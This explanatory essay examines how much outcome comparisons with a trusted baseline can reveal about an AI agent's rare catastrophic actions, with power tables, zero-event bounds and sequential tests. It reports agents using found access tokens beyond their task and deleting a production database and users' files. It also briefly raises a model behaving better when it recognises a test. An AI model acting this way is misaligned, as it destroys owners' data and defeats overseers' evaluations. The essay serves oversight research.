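# Statistical power of baseline outcome comparisons for detecting rare catastrophic actions

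## Judging an agent by its outcomes against a trusted baseline

An outcome comparison judges an AI agent only by comparing its results with those of a trusted baseline on similar tasks. The baseline, or reference policy, may be a person, an older model or a fixed procedure. Overseers use these comparisons when they cannot tell whether an agent's strategy is good by examining it. How much they learn depends on statistical power, the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. Catastrophic actions are those whose loss outweighs the gains of very many ordinary tasks. High power is easy to achieve for common faults but much harder for catastrophic actions, because a comparison can run for a long time without including one.

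The deletion of PocketOS's production database by an AI agent was a catastrophic action on the scale of a small company. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates it to April 24, 2026. PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model, was working on a routine task in the staging environment, the copy of a system that developers use for trials. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it found in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token also allowed deletion of production data at Railway, the company's infrastructure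 provider. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the production database along with the backups on the same volume. Nobody had asked for a deletion, and the agent's standing instructions warned against destructive commands that the user had not requested.

The next morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. Farrant (2026) reports in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* that the outage lasted more than 30 hours and that Crane confirmed on the Monday that the data had been recovered. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, adds that the backups had only looked unavailable in the interface, and that Railway now delays every deletion through that route by 48 hours, during which the customer can undo it.

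Could PocketOS have foreseen this by comparing the agent's ordinary results with those of a trusted baseline? The nearest thing to such a comparison is Anthropic's, between the agent's model, Claude Opus 4.6, and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the newer model was an upgrade in almost all cases. It solved 65.4% of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, against 59.8% for Opus 4.5, and the two were level at about 81% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. Anthropic also built more than a hundred coding scenarios, some of which involved risky infrastructure commands such as wiping data volumes. Opus 4.5 graded the transcripts, and Opus 4.6 came out as more cautious.

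Anyone who went by results would therefore have picked the newer model. But during internal trials, staff at Anthropic reported that the model, lacking a GitHub login, had searched for and used a misplaced token that it knew belonged to another user. In another case it destroyed a user's existing changes in a code repository. That is close to what happened at PocketOS, and it came to light because people looked at what the model did along the way. Anthropic still judged the model about as trustworthy as its predecessor, and one incident cannot overturn that judgement, because Opus 4.5 or a tired engineer might have done the same with that token. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports a later case, in which an agent deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes. News reports of this kind cover disasters but don't count the tasks that went well, so they can't be used to calculate a failure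 rate to compare with a baseline.

### Why overseers turn to outcomes

An agent may have to be judged by its results because people cannot always evaluate its behaviour directly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) argues that once AI systems exceed human abilities, people may be unable to judge efficiently whether a system's behaviour is desirable or its justification valid. The paper imagines a research agent that works in a closed datacentre for twelve hours, does what would take a person one to two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. Although a reader cannot retrace every choice behind that output, they can wait to see whether its advice works out as often as a human team's.

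Deployers cannot test everything in advance either. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list every sequence of actions open to a flexible agent, and that thorough tests of multi-step behaviour cost more than most deployers can pay. But it concludes that humans must supervise agents while they run, because reviewing outputs alone misses errors. Practice in 2025 was looser. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about 86 deployed systems. Three quarters of the teams used no formal benchmark and relied instead on expert feedback or on A/B tests, which split work between two versions and compare the results.

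The choice of baseline affects how much data the overseer can collect and which tasks it covers. Many of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed compared the time an agent took with the time other software or human staff took. A human team is the natural baseline where an agent takes over human work, but its record includes only as many tasks as people have had time to do. An older model can repeat a task as often as the overseer likes, and some of the teams already kept older models running because upgrades broke their workflows. A fixed procedure, such as a script that restarts a server and passes anything else to a technician, is the most predictable baseline, but it covers only the tasks that somebody foresaw. In each case, "trusted" means that the overseer accepts the baseline's risk, even if it is not zero. Human staff, for example, sometimes delete production databases.

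In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object that most agent benchmarks reduce a run to pass or fail. An agent that fails because of a minor syntax error gets the same mark as one that fails by deleting a branch of a code repository, and an agent that passes may have done damage along the way. They conclude that evaluators have to read the logs, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. An outcome comparison can meet part of this objection by recording all losses, whatever their source, but it can't detect near misses. If an agent picks up someone else's token and no harm follows, there is no loss to record, and only a log would show how close the agent came to causing harm.

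### What the test measures, with a common event

An outcome comparison counts *episodes*, which are complete runs of a task from start to recorded outcome. The *harm rate* is the probability that an episode contains the harm in question. Overseers can only estimate this rate from the episodes they observe, and chance affects how many of those contain the harm. A test may therefore find a difference between the agent and the baseline when there is none, and the probability of this error is its *false-alarm rate*. Its *power* is the probability that it detects a difference that exists. Overseers usually fix the false-alarm rate in advance, often at 5%. Power then depends on the number of episodes and on the effect size, which here is the gap between the true harm rates of the agent and the baseline.

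One of Anthropic's comparisons illustrates this for a common event. OpenRCA is a benchmark of 335 software failures for which a model must find the cause. Opus 4.6 fully identified the cause in 117 cases (35%) and Opus 4.5 in 90 (27%). The event here is a success, but the arithmetic is the same for a harm. If these are the true rates and someone repeats the comparison with new, independent cases for each model, a standard two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate has the approximate power shown first in the table. The table then gives the power for a gap half as wide.

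| Episodes per model | Power if true rates are 27% and 35% | Power if true rates are 27% and 31% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 10% |
| 335 | 61% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 50% |

With 335 cases per model, the test would miss a real eight-point gap about 40% of the time. (Anthropic's own comparison had somewhat more power, since both models faced the same cases and the scores averaged three runs.) With 1,000 cases per model, it would almost certainly detect that gap, but it would detect a four-point gap only about half the time. These figures are for an event that occurs in more than a quarter of episodes, so even the smallest batch contains about two dozen events. If the harm is rare, most batches of these sizes will contain no events.

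*Tail risk* is the part of expected loss that comes from rare, very bad outcomes. Two agents with the same expected loss can differ widely in tail risk if one loses a little on many tasks and the other loses nearly everything on one. The *evaluation horizon* is how long after an action its consequences are still recorded. At PocketOS, an overseer who stopped recording on the Saturday would have recorded the permanent loss of three months of bookings, while one who stopped on the Monday would have recorded a weekend of disruption. The shorter horizon would have exaggerated the harm in this case, but a short horizon is more dangerous when it ends before the harm appears.

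### The low-stakes setting

An overseer needs only average results in what the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called, in 2021, the low-stakes setting, where no small number of decisions matters much and only the average over a long period counts. In Buhl and colleagues' formal version, ρ bounds the difference in value that any single decision can make, and k is the delay, measured in decisions, before the developer can retrain the system on what happened. The setting is low-stakes if ρk is small relative to the total value at stake. Roughly, ρk is the most value a system can destroy between going wrong and being corrected.

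In a low-stakes setting, given a perfect training objective, a system that the developer keeps retraining can come within O(ρk√T) of the total value that an aligned system would have achieved over T decisions. Because this bound grows with the square root of T, increasing the number of decisions a hundredfold, from ten thousand to a million, raises the permitted shortfall only tenfold, and the shortfall per decision shrinks towards zero as T grows. The usual proof of such a bound requires a convex loss function, which neural networks do not have, so for them the bound is a reasoned expectation rather than a theorem. Thousands of small bad decisions can still add up to a great deal of damage, but this damage moves the average, so comparing averages is the right way to detect it, provided that someone measures it.

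Buhl and colleagues argue that their research agent plausibly meets the low-stakes condition, since it works offline in a datacentre that the developer regularly resets. Under that assumption, a limit on the proportion of bad outputs can be enough. The argument fails if the same agent holds a token with authority over a production database. The most harm one decision can do, ρ, then rises to the loss of everything the company stores there, and no developer retrains a model within nine seconds. The formula still holds, but it now permits a larger shortfall than the owner can accept. A rare catastrophe therefore breaks the low-stakes condition however good the agent's average is. Railway's 48-hour delay lowers ρ if the customer can reverse a deletion in that time, which moves the setting towards low stakes without any statistics.

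### A server-maintenance agent

In this example with invented figures, an agent and a baseline both handle server-maintenance tickets. Each ticket is one episode and ends in a single score that combines everything the operator values.

| | Baseline | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Score on an ordinary ticket | about 100, standard deviation 20 | about 100, standard deviation 20 |
| Cost of a catastrophe | 100,000 points | 100,000 points |
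| Catastrophe rate | 1 in 100,000 tickets | 1 in 10,000 tickets |

The agent is more dangerous than the baseline, but an overseer who sees only scores can miss this for three reasons. First, the harm may be so rare that the overseer stops counting before any catastrophe has happened, and the two records look alike. Second, the agent may earn slightly more than the baseline on ordinary tickets, which offsets the harm in the average. More tickets don't help in this case, because they only confirm more precisely that the averages match. Third, the harm may come after the ticket has been scored. For example, the agent might misconfigure a backup in March that nobody needs until autumn. The ticket closes in March with a good score, and if the operator never reopens closed tickets, the loss will not count against the agent however many tickets the comparison includes.

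## How many episodes a rare harm requires

The server-maintenance agent causes a catastrophe on 1 ticket in 10,000 and its baseline on 1 in 100,000, so a few hundred tickets from either will almost certainly include no catastrophes. A record without catastrophes is stronger evidence of safety when a dangerous agent would have been less likely to produce it.

### The chance of a clean record

If each episode independently contains the harm with probability p, the probability that n episodes all pass without harm is (1 − p)^n. For small p this is close to e^(−pn), so it depends mainly on pn, the expected number of harms in n episodes.

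| Tickets watched | Baseline has no catastrophe | Agent has no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| 10,000 | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 30,000 | 74.1% | 5.0% |
| 100,000 | 36.8% | 0.005% |

After 1,000 tickets, the dangerous agent still has a clean record nine times out of ten. Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, ran into the same problem by accident. Mao had three small language models call a tool repeatedly and made the calls fail at rates between 1 in 5 and 1 in 10,000. At the three lowest rates, 1 in 1,000 and below, all 90 runs ended without a failure. Mao, who had set the rates, knew the tool was unreliable and built a second experiment in which a failure was certain. An overseer who saw only those 90 runs and didn't know the true rate might have called the tool safe.

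The same formula gives an upper limit on the harm rate. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A higher rate would produce at least one harm in n episodes more than 95% of the time, so after n episodes without harm, 3/n is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand presented this *rule of three* to doctors in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) for surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths, and recommended it for any series longer than 30.

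*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* revisits Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example of a contrast agent, which doctors inject to make tissue visible in scans. The old agent caused 15 reactions per 10,000 patients, while the new one had caused none in 167. By the rule of three, the new agent's true rate could still be as high as 1.8%, twelve times that of the old agent. If the two agents were equally risky, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients.

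### Why no statistic does better

If the agent's ordinary tickets look like the baseline's, no statistic can detect the catastrophes with fewer tickets than the formula requires, even one that uses every ticket's score instead of only counting catastrophes.

To see why, suppose first that the baseline never causes the harm. One can then simulate the agent's record by taking n baseline episodes and replacing each of them, with probability p, by a catastrophe. With probability (1 − p)^n no replacement happens, and the result is simply a baseline record. Now take any rule that turns a record into a decision to raise an alarm or not, and let α be its false-alarm rate. On records without a replacement, the rule stays silent as often as it does for the baseline, which is with probability 1 − α. The probability β that it misses the agent therefore satisfies

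β ≥ (1 − p)^n (1 − α), and hence α + β ≥ (1 − p)^n.

With 10,000 tickets, the false-alarm and miss rates of any test for the server agent add up to at least 37%, whether the overseer compares averages or trains a neural network on the full list of scores. To get 80% power with 5% false alarms, the overseer needs at least 1.56/p episodes, or about 15,600 tickets. The simplest rule, raising the alarm at the first catastrophe, needs only slightly more. If the baseline is harmless, this rule produces no false alarms and has 80% power after 16,100 tickets.

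If the baseline also causes harm at a small rate p0, and the agent does so at rate p1, the same argument applies with a replacement probability of about p1 − p0. In the server example, the minimum rises to about 17,300 tickets.

The proof assumes that the overseer sees only outcomes, not logs, and does not select the tasks. Uesato and colleagues, by contrast, sampled failures more often than they occur in ordinary use and then reweighted them to recover the true rate. The proof also assumes that dangerous and safe agents perform equally well on ordinary tickets. If they don't, a test may detect the difference, but the dangerous agent may be the one that scores higher. For example, the model that deleted PocketOS's database did better on ordinary benchmarks than its predecessor.

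### Comparing two harm rates

The comparison is easier when the overseer already knows the baseline's rate, say from many years of records. A single catastrophe can justify an alarm only in a test of up to about 5,100 tickets, because in a longer test the baseline itself has more than a 5% chance of causing at least one. At 5,100 tickets the agent has only a 40% chance of causing at least one, so the overseer needs a longer test, with an alarm at two catastrophes. In 30,000 tickets, the baseline has a 3.7% chance of causing two or more and the agent has an 80% chance, so about 30,000 agent episodes are enough.

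Usually nobody knows the baseline's rate that well, and the overseer has to estimate both from n episodes each. The difference between the two observed rates then has a variance of about (p0 + p1)/n, since a rare event with probability p has a variance close to p. Let z_a be the number of standard errors at which the overseer raises an alarm, and z_b the extra margin that the desired power requires. The true difference has to span both:

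p1 − p0 = (z_a + z_b) √((p0 + p1)/n), which gives n = (z_a + z_b)² (p0 + p1)/(p1 − p0)².

For a one-sided false-alarm rate of 5%, z_a is 1.645, and for 80% power, z_b is 0.84, so the squared term is about 6.18. If p0 is 1 in 100,000 and p1 is 1 in 10,000, the formula gives about 84,000 tickets per arm, or 168,000 in total.

The formula treats the counts as normally distributed, which is doubtful when fewer than one catastrophe is expected in the baseline arm. An exact test avoids this approximation. If both systems were equally dangerous, each catastrophe would be equally likely to occur in either arm. Four catastrophes for the agent and none for the baseline would then happen by chance one time in 16, which is too often for a 5% test, while five against none would happen one time in 32. The exact test therefore needs at least five catastrophes for the agent when the baseline has none. It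 has about 75% power with 84,000 tickets per arm and reaches 80% at about 92,500, so the formula's estimate is roughly a tenth too low here. The same reasoning explains why so many more tickets are needed when the baseline rate has to be estimated. Two catastrophes for the agent are alarming if the baseline is known to average 0.3 over the same number of tickets, but two against none is unremarkable if the baseline rate is unknown.

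If the agent's rate is double the baseline's, the formula simplifies to about 18.5/p0 episodes per arm. The table gives the number of episodes per arm for several rates and ratios.

| Baseline harm rate | Agent 10 times as high | Agent 3 times as high | Agent twice as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 840 | 6,200 | 18,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8,400 | 62,000 | 185,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 84,000 | 620,000 | 1.85 million |
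| 1 in 1 million | 840,000 | 6.2 million | 18.5 million |
| *Harms to expect, both arms together* | *9* | *25* | *56* |

The last line is the same for every baseline rate because the overseer has to wait for a fixed number of harms, which takes longer when they are rarer. Showing that an agent is twice as dangerous as its baseline requires more than fifty catastrophes, which defeats the purpose if the episodes are live. Human baselines are especially slow to collect. A technician who closes 20 tickets a day on 250 days a year would need almost 17 years to supply the 84,000 tickets for the easiest case in the third row.

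*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against using the rule of three to compare limits instead of running a second arm. The rule applies only to records without harm, so an overseer who uses it for an agent with a clean record needs another method for a baseline that had a catastrophe. An agent with no catastrophe in 30,000 tickets gets an upper limit of 1 in 10,000, while a baseline with one catastrophe in 100,000 tickets gets an estimate of 1 in 100,000. The baseline then looks ten times safer, even though only the baseline has caused harm.

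### Comparing benchmarks with bounding them

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to the sets of prompts that developers use to test whether a model produces harmful output. Suppose a new model is supposed to have halved its predecessor's harm rate, from 1% to 0.5%. Detecting that takes 3,679 prompts per model at 5% one-sided false alarms and 80% power. Simulated comparisons at the sizes of eight existing suites all fell short:

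| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% |

XSTest and SafetyBench are at the two ends of the range. At a starting rate of 8%, four of the eight suites had enough power. Kaur assumed the same starting rates for every suite, although the suites measure different things (XSTest counts refusals of harmless requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions). The percentages describe what a test of a given size can detect and are not a ranking of the suites.

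Ruling out a high harm rate in one model takes far fewer prompts than comparing two models. A comparison needs more because both arms have chance error and because it has to detect the gap between two rates, which is smaller than the higher rate. A model with a 1% harm rate has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 prompts without harm, and seven of the eight suites are at least that long. A developer can therefore report with 95% confidence that a run on AdvBench with no harm puts the rate below 0.57%, yet be unable to say whether the new model is safer than the old one. Even the single-model bound is hard to establish at a rate of 1 in 1,000, because a model with that rate has a 59% chance of getting through all 520 AdvBench prompts without harm.

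### How far one result can move belief

A test also changes how likely the overseer should think each possibility is, and by how much depends on the *likelihood ratio*: the probability of the result if the system is dangerous, divided by its probability if the system is acceptable. Kaur calls the largest change that one result can make within a testing budget the *evidential ceiling*. For a clean record of n episodes the likelihood ratio is

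Λ = [(1 − p1)/(1 − p0)]^n.

For the server agent, 30,000 clean tickets give Λ = 0.067, which cuts the odds that its rate is 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 100,000 by a factor of 15. How far the odds have to fall depends on how bad a mistake would be. By Kaur's rule, someone who starts from even odds and considers releasing a dangerous system 100 times as bad as a needless delay has to cut them by a factor of 100, which takes about 51,000 clean tickets.

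For a fixed number of prompts, a clean record provides less evidence as harms get rarer. Suppose a developer uses 100,000 independent prompts to judge whether a harm occurs at rate p or at half that rate. A clean record can't halve the odds of p against the lower rate unless p is above about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks for such rare harms and rely on other evidence. The result applies to each scoring rule separately. A stricter rule that also counts borderline outputs makes the counted event more common, which may make the comparison feasible again.

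Kaur also calculates when a single observed harm is stronger evidence than a clean record. With 520 prompts and a choice between harm rates of p and p/2, the two are equally strong evidence at p = 1.33 in 1,000. At lower rates, the harm is stronger evidence, and at 1 in 10,000 it provides about 26 times as much information in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. At higher rates, the clean record is stronger evidence, by a factor of 1.4 at 1%.

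This last comparison is less surprising given that a rate of 1% would produce about five harms in 520 prompts, so a run with only one already favours the safer hypothesis. As Kaur notes, a single harm goes from favouring the more dangerous hypothesis to favouring the safer one at twice the crossing rate. A clean run is therefore stronger evidence than a single harm pointing the other way only when p is between about 1.3 and 2.7 in 1,000. Similarly, for the server agent, a single catastrophe in 30,000 tickets slightly favours the baseline's rate, which produces exactly one 22% of the time, against 15% for the agent's. Exactly two are 6.7 times more likely at the agent's rate, which is why the alarm has to be set to trigger at the second. One reproduced case is enough, though, to show that a model can cause a harm at all, and no number of clean runs can prove that it can't.

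### From the test to deployment

If an agent causes no harm in n test episodes, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3/n on its harm rate, or about 3N/n expected harms over N deployed tasks. An operator who sees no harm in 30,000 test tickets and then deploys the agent on a million more can't rule out 100 catastrophes. Lowering that number to one would require a test three times as long as the deployment.

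The limit is a worst case, and an operator may prefer to ask how likely the next stretch is to go well. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, answered this for software in aircraft and other critical systems, where regulators ask for failure rates such as one in a billion hours. They began with an observer who regards every failure rate as equally likely. After t0 hours without failure, this observer's probability of another t hours without failure is t0/(t0 + t), and for t = t0 that is one half. Episodes give almost the same answer. Under a uniform prior on p, the probability that m further episodes are all clean after n clean ones is

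∫(1 − p)^(n+m) dp / ∫(1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. So 30,000 clean tickets give even odds that the next 30,000 will be clean, and a 3% chance that the next million will.

Littlewood and Strigini call this prior rather unrealistic, and the result depends on it. If the observer gives more weight to low failure rates, in proportion to 1/√λ for a rate λ, their general formula gives a 71% chance of another equally long run without a failure, instead of 50%. Both priors are common ways of representing ignorance. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that with zero events the choice of prior matters so much that analysts should base it on what they know and openly say that they have done so.

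Prior knowledge can make up for a short test only if it is very strong. Littlewood and Strigini consider a system that should have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and a test of 1,000 hours in which it doesn't fail. In one of their examples, the test just convinces an observer who had already given the system a 46% chance of lasting a million hours, so it raised that chance by only four percentage points. A developer's good record isn't enough either. If eight earlier models all turned out to be safe and someone starts out ignorant of how reliable the developer's methods are, the probability that the ninth is safe is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%, and that assumes the ninth resembles the others in every way that matters.

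Updates add to the testing required, because a fix can introduce a new fault. Strictly, a changed system needs a new test record, though evidence from the old version may still have some value if the change is small. Fixes also improve reliability less and less as testing goes on, because the frequent faults show up first. In failure data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a military-style command and control system, total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure when the 40th failure occurred, and 70 times by the 130th.

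Computers have become far cheaper since then, and an operator can now run an agent through millions of simulated tickets. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that simulation makes much longer tests feasible but held that the basic message of their earlier work still stood. With enough simulated runs, the main doubts are whether the simulator behaves like the real system and whether the program that marks the results recognises a failure. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having proposed a fixed limit to what testing can show, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands, which others had attributed to them. The limit depends on how much testing the owner can afford and how much confidence the claim requires.

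All these figures assume that deployed tasks resemble the tested ones. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. A bound from AdvBench therefore can't simply be multiplied by the number of conversations a model will have. The comparison doesn't show that the benchmarks misrepresent attackers, because ordinary queries aren't attacks. If a model recognised a test and behaved better during it, a bound from that test wouldn't apply to deployment at all.

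### Running both systems on the same tasks

An overseer can give the agent and the baseline the same tickets and compare the outcomes on each one, which removes chance differences in difficulty. McNemar's test, the standard test for such paired data, uses only the tickets on which exactly one system caused the harm, because the others provide no evidence about which system is worse.

Let c be the probability that both systems cause the harm on the same task. Pairing replaces p0 + p1 in the two-arm formula with p0 + p1 − 2c, so the saving depends on how often they fail together. If catastrophes come from random slips, c is practically zero and pairing saves almost nothing. In the best case, certain tickets trigger the harm, and the agent causes it on every ticket where the baseline does. Then c equals p0, and the server comparison needs about 69,000 pairs instead of 84,000. When the agent's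 rate is double the baseline's, pairing saves much more, reducing the requirement from 18.5/p0 to 6.2/p0. The operator also needs a copy of the environment to run each ticket a second time, because a live ticket can only be closed once.

Studies of agents often use pairing when disagreements are frequent. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of AI agents on long security tasks, ran each condition from the same random starting points and based its sample size of 92 on the expected number and direction of disagreements. In *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), which concerns handoffs between agents, 144 pairs gave 80% power to detect differences of about 12 percentage points, assuming that 20 to 25% of pairs would disagree. If the server agent and its baseline slipped independently, they would disagree on about one ticket in 9,000, so 144 pairs would almost certainly contain no disagreements.

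### When episodes are not independent

Tickets from the same customer share servers, passwords and backup settings, so a mistake on one makes a mistake on the next more likely. Such groups of episodes carry less information than their number suggests. If they contain m episodes each and ρ is the correlation between two outcomes in the same group, the usual correction is

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

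With 25 tickets per customer and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the number of tickets needed per arm rises from 84,000 to about 286,000. Kaur points out that the formula corrects a variance and is only a rough guide to the chance of a clean record, for which a model of the grouping itself is better. Grouping still raises the number of tickets needed, however. Suppose the agent's catastrophes always strike ten tickets at once, because one bad configuration spreads to ten servers. The harm rate is still 1 in 10,000, but 30,000 tickets now provide only 3,000 independent chances of disaster. The agent gets through them without harm 74% of the time, compared with 5% if harms struck tickets independently.

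An overseer who runs an agent a hundred times on each of 300 tickets learns a great deal about those tickets but little about a trap that only one ticket in 10,000 contains. Published results often omit the information readers need to correct for repeated runs. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had drawn a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. Readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is more relevant to users, because the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses.

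### Looking at the data before the end

The sample sizes above hold if the overseer fixes n in advance and checks the results only once. Suppose instead that the overseer sees exactly one catastrophe in the first 30,000 tickets, runs another 30,000, and still raises the alarm at two catastrophes in total. If the agent is as safe as the baseline, this policy raises a false alarm 9.5% of the time, up from 3.7%, because the extra tickets allow more catastrophes to occur by chance while the threshold stays the same. Testing for many kinds of harm at once inflates false alarms in much the same way.

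A sequential test allows for repeated looks from the start. For two known rates the classic version is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The overseer updates the likelihood ratio after every ticket and stops when it crosses one of two limits that depend on the chosen error rates. For the server agent the rule comes out as follows:

- With no catastrophe, pass the agent after 17,300 tickets.
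- If a second catastrophe arrives before ticket 20,400, raise the alarm.
- With one catastrophe and no second, pass the agent after 42,900 tickets.
- With two catastrophes by ticket 42,900 but no alarm yet, carry on, with later limits.

This sequential test has roughly the same power as the fixed test of 30,000 tickets and produces fewer false alarms. It stops after about 18,500 tickets on average if the agent is dangerous and about 21,500 if it is as safe as the baseline. In an unlucky case, it runs for far more than 30,000 tickets.

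Wald's test requires both rates to be specified in advance. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) covers the more common case in which neither is known. It compares the success rates of a new robot controller and a baseline, one pair of trials at a time. The evaluator sets the false-alarm rate and the maximum number of trials. After each pair, testing either stops with a decision for one controller or continues. If the evidence is still weak at the maximum, the test ends without a decision. This method needed up to 40% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. But robot evaluations of this kind use 10 to 60 trials and measure successes that occur in a large share of them, so the reduction may not carry over to rare events.

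No stopping rule avoids the earlier bound. If an overseer passes every agent whose first n episodes are clean, it will pass a dangerous agent with probability at least (1 − p)^n, regardless of how the rule responds to a harm. To catch the server agent 80% of the time, the overseer must wait for about 16,100 tickets before passing an agent with a clean record.

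## How an agent can match the baseline's average and hide a larger risk

So far the server-maintenance agent has scored the same as its baseline on ordinary tickets. Suppose it now averages 109 on them instead of 100, perhaps because it closes tickets faster by skipping the backup before each change.

| | Baseline | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on an ordinary ticket | 100 | 109 |
| Catastrophe rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
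| Expected loss from catastrophes, per ticket | 1 | 10 |
| True mean score | 99 | 99 |

The two systems have the same long-run average, but most operators would care about more than that. At 10,000 tickets a year, the agent causes a catastrophe about once a year and the baseline about once a decade. A firm that goes bankrupt after its first catastrophe can't earn the loss back.

An overseer who runs 1,000 tickets through each system will probably see the agent score higher, even though the true means are equal. The agent has a 0.90 probability of causing no catastrophe in those tickets, and if it causes none, its average is about 109 against the baseline's 100. The standard error of that difference, calculated from the recorded scores, is √(20²/1,000 + 20²/1,000), or about 0.9 points. The agent therefore appears better by about ten standard errors, when two would convince most people.

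### Why the standard error misleads

A standard error estimates how much an average would vary between repetitions of the trial. The overseer calculates it from the spread of the recorded scores, which reflects only ordinary variation until the first catastrophe. The true variance of the agent's score is about 20² + 100,000²/10,000, which gives a standard deviation of 1,000 instead of 20. The true standard error of the difference is 33 points, 37 times the estimate, so a lead of nine points is only about a quarter of a standard error. A single catastrophe in the 1,000 tickets would pull the agent's average down from 109 to 9 and increase the estimated standard error, so records without one show both a higher average and a smaller estimated error.

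A longer trial stops the agent from falsely appearing better than the baseline, but it doesn't reveal the agent's greater risk. The table shows how often a one-sided 5% test of the means wrongly indicates that the agent is better, and how often an exact test on the number of catastrophes correctly detects that it is more dangerous.

| Tickets per arm | Means: agent declared better | Counts: agent found more dangerous |
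|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | practically 0% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 9% | 84% |

With more tickets, the first figure falls towards 5% and the second rises towards 100%. A comparison of means cannot distinguish the two systems at any sample size, because their means are equal. The extra nine points on ordinary tickets offset the catastrophes in the average but do not reduce their number.

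Comparing means works almost as badly when the agent's higher scores on ordinary tickets nearly offset its losses from catastrophes. If the agent scored 108 on ordinary tickets, its true mean would be 98, one point below the baseline's. Detecting that gap with 80% power takes about 6.8 million tickets per arm, while counting catastrophes still takes roughly as many tickets as it did when ordinary scores were equal. However, counting requires the overseer to decide beforehand which events are catastrophes.

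### Without a limit on losses

In the server example, the overseer knows how large a loss a catastrophe would cause. Without such knowledge, a test of the mean score can be useless, as Bahadur and Savage (1956) showed in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*. Chen (2023) lists the conditions for this result in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*. The possible score distributions all have finite means, any number is the mean of at least one of them, and mixing two of them gives another distribution in the set. Under these conditions, a test of whether the mean has a particular value, with false-alarm rate α, has power of at most α against every alternative, so the overseer could do as well by ignoring the data and raising the alarm at random with probability α.

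The proof needs only one construction. Take a flawless agent that averages 109 and never causes a catastrophe, and suppose that some test declares its mean to be different from 99 with probability 80%. Now give the agent a flaw: on each ticket, with probability ε, it loses an extra 10/ε points. Its true mean is now 99, whatever the value of ε. If ε is 1 in a million, the loss is 10 million points, and 1,000 tickets pass without it 99.9% of the time. In that case the record is simply the record of the flawless agent, and the test reacts to it in the same way. The test therefore gives the wrong verdict on the flawed agent with probability at least

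0.8 × (1 − ε)^n.

Since ε can be as small as one likes, this comes arbitrarily close to 80% for some flawed agents. A test with a false-alarm rate of 5% for all of them therefore has only 5% power for the flawless agent.

The usual tests of a mean work in large enough samples from any single distribution with finite variance. But how large the sample has to be depends on the distribution, which the overseer doesn't know. For the server agent, the false-alarm rate is still 9% instead of 5% even with 100,000 tickets.

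When losses can't be negative, the overseer can get a lower confidence bound on the mean loss by capping each loss at a fixed size and averaging the capped losses. Chen's notes set out to prove that data alone still give no useful upper bound. The overseer can therefore use outcomes to prove that an agent's mean loss is high, but can't prove that it is low unless something else limits the losses.

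A known cap on the loss from a single catastrophe makes a useful test possible again. After n tickets without a catastrophe, the rule of three puts an upper bound of about 3/n on the catastrophe rate. If L is the cap in points, the loss hidden from the average is at most about 3L/n per ticket. With a cap of 100,000 points, the overseer needs about 33,000 tickets without a catastrophe to show that the hidden loss is below nine points, the size of the agent's apparent lead, and with a cap of 1,000 points, about 330.

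Setting the cap requires knowing what the agent can reach and what the operator can undo, for example through Railway's delay on deletions. At PocketOS, a cap based on the token's intended purpose would have been far too low.

### Imitating a skilled fund manager

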